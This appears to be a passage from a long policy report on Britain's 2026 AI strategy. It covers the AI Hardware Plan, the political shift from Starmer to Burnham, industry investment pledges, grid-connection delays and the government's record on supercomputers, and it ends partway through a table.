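The Homelessness Data Lab is a charity project that the government is taking part in. Homewards, the homelessness programme that Prince William launched in 2023, set it up with LandAid, a property industry charity, and the software company Salesforce. Computer Weekly's *Prince William charity and Salesforce set up data lab to tackle homelessness* listed the housing ministry, local councils and the charities Crisis and Centrepoint among the lab's more than 25 members. In his first week in office, Burnham separately pledged to end street homelessness.

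The lab's premise is that people often show warning signs long before they lose their homes, but no single organisation sees them all. A bank might notice missed payments, a council might know about rent arrears, and a doctor might know that a patient has become too ill to work. Even basic information is hard to collect. Computer Weekly reported that Centrepoint once had to send freedom of information requests to more than 300 councils to find out how many young people were homeless.

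Malay Mail's *Prince William wants AI to spot homelessness in the UK* (2026), an AFP report, said the work could involve organisations sharing data on people's finances, benefits and health. The Royal Foundation's *Prince William joins tech leaders at London Tech Week* (2026) also mentioned "digital platforms" as a source. The lab has not published a list of the data it will use.

These are some of the most private facts about a person. Dan Hughes, a LandAid trustee, warned at London Tech Week that the lab had to use them without risking people's privacy. Someone who tells a doctor about depression doesn't expect a bank or landlord to find out. If people feared that, they might stop asking for help, and the lab would lose the warning signs it depends on.

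Prediction also produces many false alarms, because few people become homeless in any one year. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 households, 1,000 will lose their homes this year. A system that identified 80% of those households and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 800 correctly and 4,950 by mistake, so only about one in seven flags would be correct.

A flag that leads only to an unnecessary phone call from a debt adviser does little harm, but one that reached a lender or landlord could make it harder for someone to borrow or rent, and so help to cause the homelessness it predicted. The lab could avoid much of this risk by showing the names only to the council or charity that offers help. It could also use anonymous data to find the streets or kinds of household most at risk, though it would then miss individual families elsewhere.

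Some of the lab's work doesn't need this kind of prediction. TechRadar's *Prince William's Homewards programme wants to use big data and AI* (2026) reported that Salesforce would supply AI agents to free up staff time, and other members plan to improve coordination between local services. The Next Web noted at the launch that the lab had announced no budget, deadlines or measures of success. The clearest measure would be whether fewer people lose their homes in the six Homewards locations than in similar places without the lab.

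## What political case did Starmer make, and did it outlast him?

Starmer argued on 8 June that the state should back British AI companies and make sure people across the country share the rewards. Two weeks later he announced his resignation, and on 20 July Andy Burnham became prime minister. Burnham kept the AI Hardware Plan almost unchanged but broke up DSIT, the department that wrote it. His ministers now present the plan as a way to bring industry back to Britain.

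### Three options, and several he left out

Starmer told London Tech Week that Britain could respond to AI in three ways. It could ignore the technology and hope for the best. It could remove the guardrails, even if that concentrated wealth and power and made the internet more dangerous for children. Or it could take "a third path", in which the government backs British companies and the whole country benefits.

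Hardly anyone in British politics wants to ignore AI or scrap every rule, so rejecting those positions does little to justify Starmer's own. His third path also combines a decision about how strictly to regulate AI with a separate one about how much to spend on British suppliers. Someone could want strict rules and still think £400m is too much to spend on unproven chips.

Starmer left out the most direct alternative to the hardware plan, which is to adopt AI quickly and buy the best hardware from whoever makes it. Researchers would get proven machines sooner, but startups would have to find their first customers elsewhere. The main argument against this alternative is that a foreign government could cut off the supply. The City AM article *Starmer* described reducing dependence on overseas infrastructure as an aim of the strategy, but in the published speech Starmer said only that Britain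 should be "sovereign" and did not name a threat.

Starmer's case also left out the idea of slowing AI down. Kendall addressed it the next day, when she accused "other political parties and politicians" of wanting to retreat from progress, but she did not name the parties. She argued that retreating would betray British talent and would not work even if Britain tried it.

The government could also have built more. On 16 June Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, proposed that the institute lead a team to train a British AI model. He put the cost at millions of pounds, not billions of dollars. The minister promised to reply by letter, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a transcript of the exchange.

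Officials removed party-political passages from the published text of Starmer's speech, including one immediately after he introduced the third path, so he may have said more about rival policies in the hall.

### From soap to data centres

Starmer's main example was a former Unilever soap factory in Warrington, in north-west England. The town had made soap there for over 130 years, and the site is now becoming an AI data centre. Starmer promised skilled jobs but gave no number. Data centres need many workers during construction and relatively few afterwards, so this one may employ fewer people than the factory did.

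The example also has little to do with the chip purchases he announced later in the speech. He did not say who would own the data centre or whose chips it would use. The companies that won the December contracts design their products in and around London, Oxford and Bristol, and a town like Warrington would gain only indirectly from their success.

Starmer argued for public spending by saying that government should be a partner to companies as well as their regulator. It would fund research, help companies raise money to grow, and buy some of their products. He also pointed out that British startups had raised almost half of all European tech investment so far that year. This suggests a healthy industry, but it weakens the argument for subsidy, because companies that can raise private money have less need of public money. A stronger argument would have been that a chip company needs a first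 customer even when it has plenty of cash.

### How the message had changed since 2025

In January 2025, Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, emphasising speed. Britain would build data centres quickly, spread AI through public services, and test the technology before regulating it. At London Tech Week that June, he appeared with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and promised £1bn to expand public compute twentyfold. His case for Britain as an "AI maker, not an AI taker" then still allowed the country to rely on American chips.

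By June 2026 he wanted to buy from companies that might compete with Nvidia. He also talked much more about people who feared losing out. The slogan does not appear in the published speech, although Hansard's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) records Kendall using it in Parliament as recently as March.

Kendall's case for an active state was more selective than Starmer's. She again held up Olympic funding as a model. That funding took Britain from 36th in the medal table in 1996 to second in 2016, but it also meant cutting money for weaker sports, and Kendall did not say which parts of the AI industry should get less. Olympic funders also see a clear result every four years, while a chip company can take longer than that to sell anything.

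The two arguments conflict. Starmer promised that communities everywhere would feel the rewards, but if public money follows existing strengths, much of it will go to places that already have good universities and technology companies. The government could reconcile the two by taxing successful companies and spending the proceeds elsewhere, but that would take years and depend on the companies succeeding first.

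### Does AI need public consent?

Starmer argued that people had to see benefits where they live "for any of it to carry consent". He mentioned workers worried about their jobs, parents worried about their children, and people outside London who expected to get nothing. In response, he offered training, AI tutors and a tool for jobseekers, and promised local investment.

Starmer treated consent mainly as something the government could earn by delivering benefits, and he did not offer communities any new way to refuse a data centre or negotiate its terms. But in a survey of about 3,500 people that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. The survey asked about uses such as cancer screening and facial recognition, so it is limited evidence of what people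 think about data centres, but it suggests that benefits alone will not be enough to win consent.

Starmer's firmest demand was for technology companies to add device controls that would stop children sending or receiving sexually explicit images. He said he would change the law if they refused, but set no deadline. To work, the controls would have to recognise explicit images on the phone and reliably check the user's age. They would also sometimes block innocent pictures.

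As evidence that the government would act, Starmer cited its dispute earlier in the year over explicit AI images and Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok. These guardrails address harm to individuals. He proposed no new rules for the most powerful AI models, a subject Parliament debated the following week.

### What did the other parties say?

The Liberal Democrats were pressing ministers on technological dependence before the plan came out. On 1 June one of their peers, Lord Clement-Jones, asked how the Sovereign AI Fund would reduce the public sector's reliance on foreign cloud companies. Baroness Lloyd replied that the fund would reduce "strategic dependence" but was not meant to replace those companies or make Britain self-sufficient (Hansard, 2026).

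Detailed responses to the hardware plan from the Conservatives, the Greens and Reform UK are hard to find. The best record of early political reaction is a House of Lords exchange on 16 June, four days after Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The published transcript omits the names and parties of most speakers.

Nobody in that exchange objected to spending £1.1bn on hardware. One peer warned that relying on American companies in health, education and security had created a critical vulnerability. Another said the American government's action against the models was a justified response to security flaws. A third wanted the AI Security Institute to have legal power to delay or stop the launch of dangerous models, because Anthropic had released the two models after the institute found ways around their safeguards. The minister defended the existing system, in which each industry's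 regulator oversees AI in its own field.

Peers also wanted to know what ministers meant by "sovereign". In a Commons debate in March, one MP had suggested it meant technology that a foreign power could not switch off, according to Hansard's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026). The minister instead told the Lords that it meant having leverage through technologies other countries cannot do without. A British chip company could meet the minister's definition even if British hospitals still ran on software that an American company could withdraw.

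### Why Starmer left

Starmer's resignation had little to do with AI. Labour lost more than 1,000 council seats in the May local elections, and many of its MPs asked him to resign, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles* (2026). Associated Press' *Starmer announces he'll resign as UK prime minister* (2026) listed among the reasons for his unpopularity weak growth, poor public services, the cost of living, and his appointment of Peter Mandelson, a friend of Jeffrey Epstein, as ambassador to Washington. Reform UK was leading the national polls.

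Burnham, mayor of Greater Manchester for nine years, needed a seat in Parliament before he could stand for the leadership. He won the Makerfield by-election on 18 June, and Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June. Wes Streeting, the only other declared contender, then backed Burnham (Morning Star's *Burnham to take over as PM within weeks as Starmer finally quits* (2026)). Burnham won nominations from 379 of Labour's 403 MPs and faced no opponent.

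Kendall left the government on the day Burnham took office, so both politicians who launched the hardware plan were gone within six weeks of London Tech Week. In her parting statement, she defended the plan and argued that Britain needed "greater leverage and sovereign control" over AI (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*).

### Who runs the plan now?

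Burnham abolished DSIT the same day. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) said he wanted to make technology central to economic and social policy instead of treating it as a separate sector.

| Responsibility | Where it went |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
| Science policy, UKRI, AIRR and the Sovereign AI Fund | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
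| Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| National security checks on takeovers (previously in the Cabinet Office) | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

Narayan kept the AI brief and moved to the Cabinet Office. He now attends Cabinet, though not as a full member, and Ball found it unclear how much of the government's AI work he would oversee day to day. For example, Narayan speaks for the hardware plan, but Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, runs the department in charge of the supercomputers and the investment fund.

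Reynolds's department, already a customer of the chip companies and an investor in them, now also checks foreign bids to take them over (last row of the table). The officials who judge whether a takeover is a security risk therefore work in a department that could profit from the sale.

Peers attacked the reorganisation within a day. One called it a "phenomenal waste of time" and another warned that a year is an eternity in AI (Koopman (2026), in *'Phenomenal waste of time'*). Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told Koopman that science and AI would struggle for attention in a department that also handles steel and workers' rights. In September, ministers admitted that parts of DSIT had not yet been assigned to a new department (Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

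The government missed its summer deadline for the chip contracts, and the reorganisation may have contributed. A consultant who works with the government told Ball in July that he expected to get nothing done before September or October. But the contracts were technically difficult, and the original deadline was tight, so they might have been late anyway.

### The plan becomes "reindustrialisation"

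In his first speech as prime minister, Burnham promised to reindustrialise Britain, according to Xinhua's *Andy Burnham officially becomes British prime minister* (2026). Within a week Narayan described AI chips as part of that effort. He told the Financial Times that the economic leverage lay in hardware, and that he wanted the value of British inventions such as Arm's to stay in Britain. He also rejected "tech boosterism" and promised regulation to protect jobs and national security (The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026)).

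In June the UK government promoted the plan as support for growth, jobs, national security and competitiveness. By December its language had changed, and Reynolds called the chip contracts part of a "mission to reindustrialise Britain". His Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade presented them alongside support for quantum computing and training for young people in manufacturing and defence. Narayan spoke of creating jobs "from Newport to Northumberland".

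The published versions of Starmer's and Kendall's London Tech Week speeches do not use the word "reindustrialise", but they already contained the idea. Starmer told a story about new industry in Warrington, a town that had lost its old one. Kendall used Inmos to make a similar point. But the new language describes the plan poorly, because reindustrialisation usually means factories, and the government still expects British companies to design leading-edge chips and have them made abroad. Narayan himself acknowledged that Britain has little chip manufacturing.

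### What changed apart from the language?

The plan's funding has changed very little. Burnham replaced the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, with John Healey in July (Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*), but on 8 December the Cabinet Office still gave the plan's value as £1.1bn, which suggests that no budget decision had significantly enlarged or cut it. The extra £5m for the Scaling Inference Lab and the £9.8m AIRR Foundry add only 1.3% to the plan, even if all £14.8m is new money.

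Burnham could have dropped the hardware plan, which had not yet cost much. In his first week he scrapped Starmer's digital identity scheme and said the money would help pay for a tax cut on electricity bills. He kept the hardware plan, probably in part because it suited his message about industry and companies were already expecting the contracts.

Narayan's other requests have made less visible progress. In July he asked for visa reform for engineers and faster planning approval for infrastructure, but neither was among the achievements the Cabinet Office listed in December. The list did include up to £25m of cloud credits from Amazon Web Services for British chip designers, and work with India on supply chains. The credits are useful, but they show how much British companies still rely on American compute, even to design alternatives to American chips.

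The bigger change is in how ministers talk about the dangers of AI. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) called the public's safety and security the government's "overriding priority" and kept open all possible interventions. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could begin to cause significant harm. He has promised to push for major international safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

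Starmer asked how Britain could benefit from AI without leaving people behind. Burnham also asks how to protect the country from AI itself, and the hardware plan does little to help with that. Its £18m for hardware security could make some cyberattacks harder, but buying British inference chips will not stop a dangerous model from running on other chips.

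## How did industry respond, and has it changed what companies build?

Technology companies mostly welcomed the hardware plan, but by December 2026 there was little sign that it had changed what they build in Britain, except at the three chip designers with government contracts. The largest private pledges made at London Tech Week built on earlier plans and will mostly pay for American equipment. The wait for a grid connection has had a more visible effect, delaying one of the country's biggest AI data centres.

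### Who liked the plan?

Much of the early praise came from people whose organisations could benefit. Andy McLean, chief executive of the UK Semiconductor Centre, was encouraged that the government was matching private investment in chips, according to ITPro's *UK's AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry*. McLean's centre is helping to design the plan's innovation programme. Steve Brierley, who runs the quantum computing company Riverlane, wanted the government to act as a "smart buyer" and to plan for AI, supercomputing and quantum technology together. Riverlane would have more to sell if DSIT's successor adds the optional quantum module to the new supercomputer.

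Hazell recounted that Matt Harris, who runs Hewlett Packard Enterprise in the UK and Ireland, argued that Britain could not outspend the hyperscalers but could "out-strategise" them. His company built Isambard-AI and could bid to supply the next machine.

The cyber security company NCC Group supported the strategy but warned against confusing sovereignty with isolationism. In NCC Group's *News Reaction* (2026), Kat Sommer, the company's director of government affairs, called for Britain to rely less on foreign suppliers in critical areas while continuing to work with trusted partners. Kendall had said much the same at RUSI, and ministers had not proposed isolationism. NCC Group sells security and assurance services, and Sommer also wanted Britain to build on its strengths in those fields.

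Support from an organisation with nothing to sell is more informative. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), a July commentary from the foreign policy think tank Chatham House, advised the next prime minister to build national strengths and alliances that would give Britain leverage. That supports the plan's general direction, but not necessarily the decision to spend £400m on new chips.

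Sceptics worried more about delivery and scale. In *Starmer opens London Tech Week with AI investment push*, Bacudo (2026) noted that the government had given few details of how the compute programme would work. This adds to techUK's doubts about whether officials can choose between chip designs. In *London Tech Week 2026*, The Next Web (2026) asked whether the billions announced that week would produce companies that stayed in Britain or "simply more rented compute".

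Some business leaders thought the plan was far too small. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that British technology bosses asked Burnham in September to commit more than £20bn to sovereign AI infrastructure. That is about 18 times the value of the hardware plan, and British technology companies would presumably receive much of that money.

### What was in the week's £6bn?

At the end of London Tech Week, the UK government announced that companies had promised more than £6bn of investment and around 8,000 jobs. Its *Britain powers ahead on AI with billions of pounds of new investment* presented these totals as a sign of Britain's strength in AI, but they include a lot that has little to do with AI.

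Amazon's two warehouses in Northamptonshire account for over £1bn and up to 4,000 of the jobs. Eros Innovation, an entertainment company, accounts for another 3,000 or more, mostly through 15 film and television productions. The jobs on the government's list total about 8,500, so the two companies supply more than four-fifths of them. Reflection AI's 1,000 make up about two-thirds of the rest. The £6bn also includes £150m of public money, which the British Business Bank is putting into the Playground Global fund.

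AMD and Nebius supply most of the investment. The table compares their pledges with Reflection's and with a plan by BT and Nscale, a British data centre company. Ministers and suppliers also cited that plan as progress on sovereign AI.

| Pledge | Was it new in June? | Firmest public commitment | Whose chips? | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, up to £2bn | The total was new, but some projects were not | None with a sum attached | AMD | No spending total published |
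| Nebius, about £1.7bn | Three new sites, after a first in 2025 | Ten-year deal for 22MW in Harlow | Nvidia | Newport site announced in August |
| BT and Nscale, up to 14MW | No, announced in April | None published | Nvidia | No opening announced |
| Reflection AI, over 1,000 jobs | The target was new, but the London office was not | Move to a larger office | None promised for Britain | No headcount published |

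### AMD's £2bn and Nebius's £1.7bn

AMD (2026) announced "plans to invest up to £2bn" over five years. That wording allows it to spend much less, and the company gave no breakdown of the figure. Bacudo reported that some of the money would go directly into British startups. AMD also announced a partnership with Imperial College London, under which they "intend to explore" ways of running research software better on AMD's chips.

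Two of the main projects in AMD's announcement, the Zenith and Sunrise supercomputers in Cambridge, are publicly funded, with AMD as a supplier. Zenith cost £36m and ITPro put Sunrise at £45m. Even if AMD counted the full price of both machines towards its pledge, more than £1.9bn would remain.

The investment should also help AMD sell chips. Researchers who learn to use ROCm, AMD's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software, are more likely to choose its hardware later. That would weaken Nvidia's hold on the market, but British chip startups would then have to win developers away from two American systems.

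The Nebius pledge is more specific. Its British sites are due to reach 65MW in 2027, more than twice the power of the planned national supercomputer. That is at least two years before the supercomputer is in full service. 65MW would run around 32,000 GPUs at about 2kW each, six times as many as Isambard-AI has. But Nebius will charge its customers, whereas researchers use Isambard-AI for free.

Nebius signed a ten-year deal for 22MW, about a third of the 65MW, at a data centre in Harlow, Essex, according to ITPro's *Nvidia touts its contribution to UK sovereign AI plans*. The site's owner, Kao Data, confirmed that the deal was part of the £1.7bn. In August, Vantage Data Centers (2026) announced that Nebius would also install Nvidia equipment at its campus in Newport. Ark is spending £807m to expand a data centre park at Longcross in Surrey, partly to house Nebius.

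Nebius was expanding quickly before the hardware plan. It opened its first British site in November 2025. In March 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $2bn in the company to help it install more than 5GW of Nvidia systems worldwide by the end of 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026). The 65MW in Britain is 1.3% of 5GW.

Government policy may still have influenced where the equipment went. Newport is in the South Wales AI Growth Zone, and Nebius (2026) linked its British investment to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. But that plan came out almost a year and a half before the hardware plan.

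Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported in November that Nebius had faced data centre delays but that its latest quarterly revenue had risen by 571%. The revenue growth points to strong demand. It is unclear whether the delays affect any of the British sites.

### BT, Nscale and Reflection AI

BT and Nscale announced their plan on 23 April, more than six weeks before London Tech Week and five days before Kendall promised a hardware plan. Nscale intends to build up to 14MW of capacity at three existing BT sites using Nvidia equipment, and BT will provide the infrastructure and network connections (Nscale, 2026). The companies gave no price or completion date.

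Reuters reported that BT had already launched a service the previous December to keep customers' data in Britain, in response to customer demand for greater resilience. BT and Nscale also pointed to rules on where organisations may keep data, which matter to banks and hospitals whatever the government does about chips. A data centre in Britain can help organisations meet those rules even if all its processors are American.

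Reflection, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, has promised jobs rather than machines. It plans to hire more than 100 people in Britain within a year and to have over 1,000 roles there within three. It was already recruiting. Its job advertisement *Office Manager* dates the London office to 2025 and describes a move to about 8,000 square feet in King's Cross. At a typical 100 square feet per person, the new office would hold about 80 people, which is roughly enough for the first year's hiring. A staff of 1,000 would need about 12 times the space.

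London's supply of AI researchers probably explains Reflection's expansion better than the hardware plan does. Google DeepMind is also based in King's Cross. The Canadian company Cohere is almost tripling its London office space, citing local talent and growing demand for sovereign AI (Cohere, 2026). British AI startups will have to compete with these companies for staff.

Reflection made a much larger commitment to buying compute in July, when it signed a $1bn deal with Nebius for Nvidia's newest chips (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*). Neither company has tied that capacity to Britain, so it should not count as part of the pledge.

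### Has the policy changed anyone's decision?

The hardware plan probably did not cause AMD's and Nebius's pledges, because the companies announced them on the same day as the plan and investments of this size take months to prepare. Ministers may have discussed the plan with companies beforehand, and AMD mentioned it in its announcement. But AMD said only that its investment was in line with government policy, not that the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

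The plan could have had more influence on which suppliers British organisations choose. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same organisations where they ran their AI before and after June 2026, and why any of them moved. Independent surveys of this kind are hard to find. NVIDIA reported in June that the number of AI cloud companies planning to install equipment in Britain had doubled in a year, but it did not give the numbers. NVIDIA sells chips to those companies, and the increase came before the hardware plan.

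NVIDIA quoted Talfan Evans, the chief executive of Cursive, as saying that sovereignty was now "a buying criterion". Cursive is not a typical customer, because it receives free public compute as one of the startups that Sovereign AI supports. The financial company Revolut has moved to Nebius's cloud, rebuilding its AI systems there. Its head of AI, Pavel Nesterov, said it chose Nebius for reliability and cost, and did not mention sovereignty.

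Prima Mente, another company that Sovereign AI supports, also trains and runs its models on Nebius. Its founder, Ravi Solanki, valued having infrastructure nearby because it would let the company run more experiments. This suggests public support can bring customers to commercial data centres in Britain, though Nebius is Dutch and the chips it uses are American.

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) agreed to help design Lumen Sovereign, Cosine's planned model, according to LSEG's *Accelerating trusted AI adoption* (2026). Like the earlier partners, it has not promised to buy the finished product.

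Contract terms would be a better test of how much customers care about control. A company worried about losing access to a foreign AI service should want to know how it could leave and what it would use instead. Yet *UK tech sovereignty*, by the law firm TLT, observes that customers and suppliers consistently give these questions low priority when they negotiate AI contracts. If that is typical, many British organisations still treat sovereignty as less important than price or performance.

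This could change for reasons unrelated to the hardware plan. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June gave customers a far more direct reason to worry about foreign suppliers than the plan did. If customers later moved to British providers, it would be hard to tell which event was responsible, because the two were only four days apart.

The week's one completed launch came on 8 June, when the Scottish company Argyll Data Development opened to customers an AI inference cloud that runs entirely in British data centres, according to Capacity's *UK government commits £400m to AI chip purchases in sovereign compute push* (2026). Argyll must have begun work on it well before then. Its chips come from the American company SambaNova and can run in ordinary data centres without liquid cooling or special power equipment.

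### Waiting for electricity

Grid delays at Nscale's main British project show why low-power chips might appeal to customers. The company plans a £2bn data centre in Loughton, Essex, full of Nvidia GPUs. In July, *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported that its 90MW grid connection would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027. By October, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the expected delay had grown to years.

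Microsoft, which was to be the site's main customer, pulled out the same month, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. Nscale had planning permission, and it raised $2bn in March and later arranged a $900m credit facility. The Next Web's *Britain's flagship AI data centre can't get the power to switch on* called the obstacle "physical, not financial". Nscale has been talking to the Californian company Bloom Energy about generating power for the project.

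Part of the problem is how Britain used to allocate grid connections. Companies joined a queue in the order they signed a contract, even if they had no customers or money to build. Data Centre Review's *Nscale's £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) explained that some investors apply for a connection in the hope of selling the site to a data centre operator. Many of these projects will never be built, but they can still delay the ones that are ready.

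In 2025, the energy regulator Ofgem approved new rules for the queue for grid connections, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Projects that are ready to build and that the electricity system needs now move ahead of speculative ones. This should help companies like Nscale, but the substations and cables still have to be built. *The New Race for Power*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, put the wait for a large data centre at seven or eight years.

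Some developers have had to accept even later dates. BCLP's *The energy nexus* reported that viable projects had been offered connections in 2037 or later. It also cited a survey by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend in which 48% of data centre developers named access to power as their biggest scheduling constraint. The survey covers many countries, so Britain is not unusual in having this problem.

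The National Energy System Operator, which plans Britain's electricity network, expects data centres to use 22 terawatt hours a year by 2030, up from 5 in 2025. The increase is equivalent to almost 2GW of continuous demand. Nebius's 65MW would account for about 3% of it.

High electricity prices are a separate problem. In April, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its planned British data centre project, and blamed energy costs and regulation, according to Tech Economy's *OpenAI Pauses 'Stargate UK' Data Centre Project Over High Energy Costs, Regulation* (2026). At 20p per kilowatt hour, a company using 65MW around the clock would pay about £114m a year. It would save £57m a year, or £285m over five years, in a country where power cost half as much. Those five-year savings equal about a sixth of what Nebius is investing in Britain and are large enough to affect where a company builds.

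Expensive and scarce electricity could help British chip designers in their home market. If a new chip does twice as much work per unit of energy, a data centre can serve twice as many requests without waiting for a larger grid connection. Lumai claims its hardware uses 90% less power than a GPU, a saving that would be especially valuable there if independent tests confirmed it. The hardware plan could therefore eventually ease the electricity shortage, but it does not fund new grid connections, and the first chips bought under it are not due until 2028.

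The £20bn that technology bosses requested would not solve the problem quickly either. At Nebius's cost of about £26m per megawatt, it would pay for roughly 770MW of AI data centres, which would need more than eight times as much power as the Essex site that Nscale cannot yet connect.

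## Does Britain deliver the computing it promises?

The British government has finished three AI supercomputers since 2023, although the first two opened about a year late. Its record on bigger projects is worse. It cancelled an £800m supercomputer in Edinburgh and then revived a version of it, and two large private projects that ministers had celebrated have stalled. In December 2026 the government said it had "delivered" more than £300m of investment in AI hardware in six months, but signed contracts account for less than half of that.

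### Public promises since 2023

| Promise | Date | Sum | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI and Dawn, AIRR's first phase | 2023 | About £250m | Summer 2024 | Launched in July 2025 |
| Edinburgh exascale supercomputer | October 2023 | £800m | 2025 | Cancelled in August 2024 |
| More money for AIRR | November 2023 | £500m | Two years | Cancelled in August 2024 |
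| Twentyfold expansion of AIRR | January 2025, with £1bn promised in June | Over £1bn | 2030 | Zenith added; most of the capacity still to come |
| New Edinburgh supercomputer | June 2025 | Up to £750m | Early 2028 | Building under construction; no supplier announced |
| Compute Roadmap | July 2025 | Up to £2bn, including the AIRR and Edinburgh money | 2030 | Under way |
| National AI supercomputer | June 2026 | £750m, probably from the AIRR money | Early 2028 for the first phase, 2029–30 for the rest | First chips ordered; no site announced |

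The sums in this table add up to about £6bn, but ministers cancelled £1.3bn of that and announced some of the rest more than once. The UK government's current commitment is the "up to £2 billion" in its Compute Roadmap.

Ministers said in 2023 that Isambard-AI and Dawn would both be running from summer 2024. In July 2024 Isambard-AI was still under construction, and Dawn had only about 400 of its 1,024 chips available to early users, according to an answer by Kanishka Narayan on Parallel Parliament. Both were fully working a year later, and neither had gained any more chips by April 2026.

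Zenith is therefore the only new machine the twentyfold expansion has produced so far. AIRR had 21 AI exaflops in 2025 and needs another 399 to reach its target. If Zenith supplies 5 to 10 exaflops, the government has delivered about 1% to 3% of the extra capacity in almost two of the five years.

That makes the programme look further behind than it is. A supercomputer adds its capacity all at once, and chips bought in 2028 will do more for the same money than chips bought in 2025. The £250m cloud contract listed on Find a Tender could also add capacity sooner, because the supplier would rent out chips in existing data centres. But nearly everything depends on the new AI supercomputer arriving on time.

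### How Edinburgh lost its supercomputer and got it back

UKRI believed by 2021 that some scientific problems needed an exascale computer, one that can reach an exaflop. It worked with the business department of the time on a case for building one, but the project did not get approval. Official reviews in 2021 and 2023 restated the need, and the 2023 review called for an exascale machine by 2026.

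The Conservative government chose Edinburgh in October 2023 and planned to open the machine in 2025. The university spent £31m on a new wing to house it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*. Labour won the election in July 2024 and withdrew the money on 2 August, along with the extra £500m for AIRR. Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024) compared the decision to HS2, the high-speed railway that the previous government had cut short.

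The two parties disagree about who was to blame for the cancellation of the Edinburgh supercomputer. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* (2025), DSIT said the Conservatives had promised the money without putting it in the department's budget, which Conservatives have repeatedly disputed. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, blamed short-term affordability in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026). The project was easy to cancel because nobody had yet ordered the computer.

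Ministers revived the supercomputer project ten months later with up to £750m, as EPCC's *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025) announced. The National Audit Office expects the new machine to start up in December 2027 and open to researchers in early 2028. ARCHER2, the machine it replaces, was due to close in November 2026, which leaves a 13-month gap. UKRI plans to cover part of that gap with smaller computers and give ARCHER2's users priority on them.

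The gap could be expensive. EPCC cites an independent report that put ARCHER2's benefits to the economy at more than £4.2bn. Spread over five years of service, that is £70m a month, or £910m over 13 months. The real loss should be much smaller, because researchers can use other machines and will postpone many projects rather than abandon them, but a tenth of that figure would still be £91m.

The delay may also have made the project less ambitious. EPCC says the new computer will reach an exaflop, but the National Audit Office expected it to do so only in the best case. Its speed will remain uncertain until UKRI chooses the hardware.

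UKRI is behind on that too. In October 2025 it planned to invite bids the following February and start the contract in September 2026, according to a procurement record from the Cabinet Office (2026). It dropped the competition in July 2026, when it invoked the national security exemption. It now expects to announce a supplier in early 2027, at least four months after the contract was due to start. The exemption will probably also mean fewer public notices about what UKRI is buying and when.

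### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office reported in March 2026, three months before the hardware plan, so its findings cover the older machines. It concluded that DSIT and UKRI had been too slow to replace ageing supercomputers. The 2021 and 2023 reviews had both recommended publishing a plan for how new systems would replace old ones, but the government did not publish one until the Compute Roadmap of July 2025.

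Delays are particularly harmful with supercomputers because they need replacing after about five years. ARCHER2 would have been the 13th fastest in the world if it had opened in May 2020 as planned. It opened 18 months late, in 22nd place, and had fallen to 88th by the time of the audit.

ARCHER2 was late because its advanced hardware and new software needed much more testing than expected. The new AI supercomputer is riskier, since it will combine chips from three startups that have never supplied a national machine. An 18-month delay would push its first phase from early 2028 into the second half of 2029, probably too late to guide the second chip purchase.

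The auditors also criticised UKRI for fixing some project budgets before it understood the costs. Their worst example was the upgrade of a research aircraft, which UKRI had called "very low risk" in its business case. UKRI spent £46m of the £49m budget and then decided to retire the aircraft. The AI supercomputer's budget has a similar weakness, because ministers set it at £750m before they had a site, a building or a main supplier.

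The aircraft was an extreme case. Of 24 large research projects under way in December 2025, 14 reported no major threat to delivery. The National Audit Office also praised the National Quantum Computing Centre, where officials approved some work early and planned in phases. In 2025 the Treasury promised the centre at least £287m over ten years. It is one of only two DSIT programmes whose budget extends beyond the current spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years.

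### Private projects that ministers counted as successes

Ministers often mention private data centres alongside public supercomputers, although companies can cancel them without asking Parliament or paying the government anything. The main examples have gone badly:

| Project | What was promised | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Growth Zones | £28bn of private investment; over 15,000 jobs by 2030 | Five zones named; some sites had no private investor in spring 2026 |
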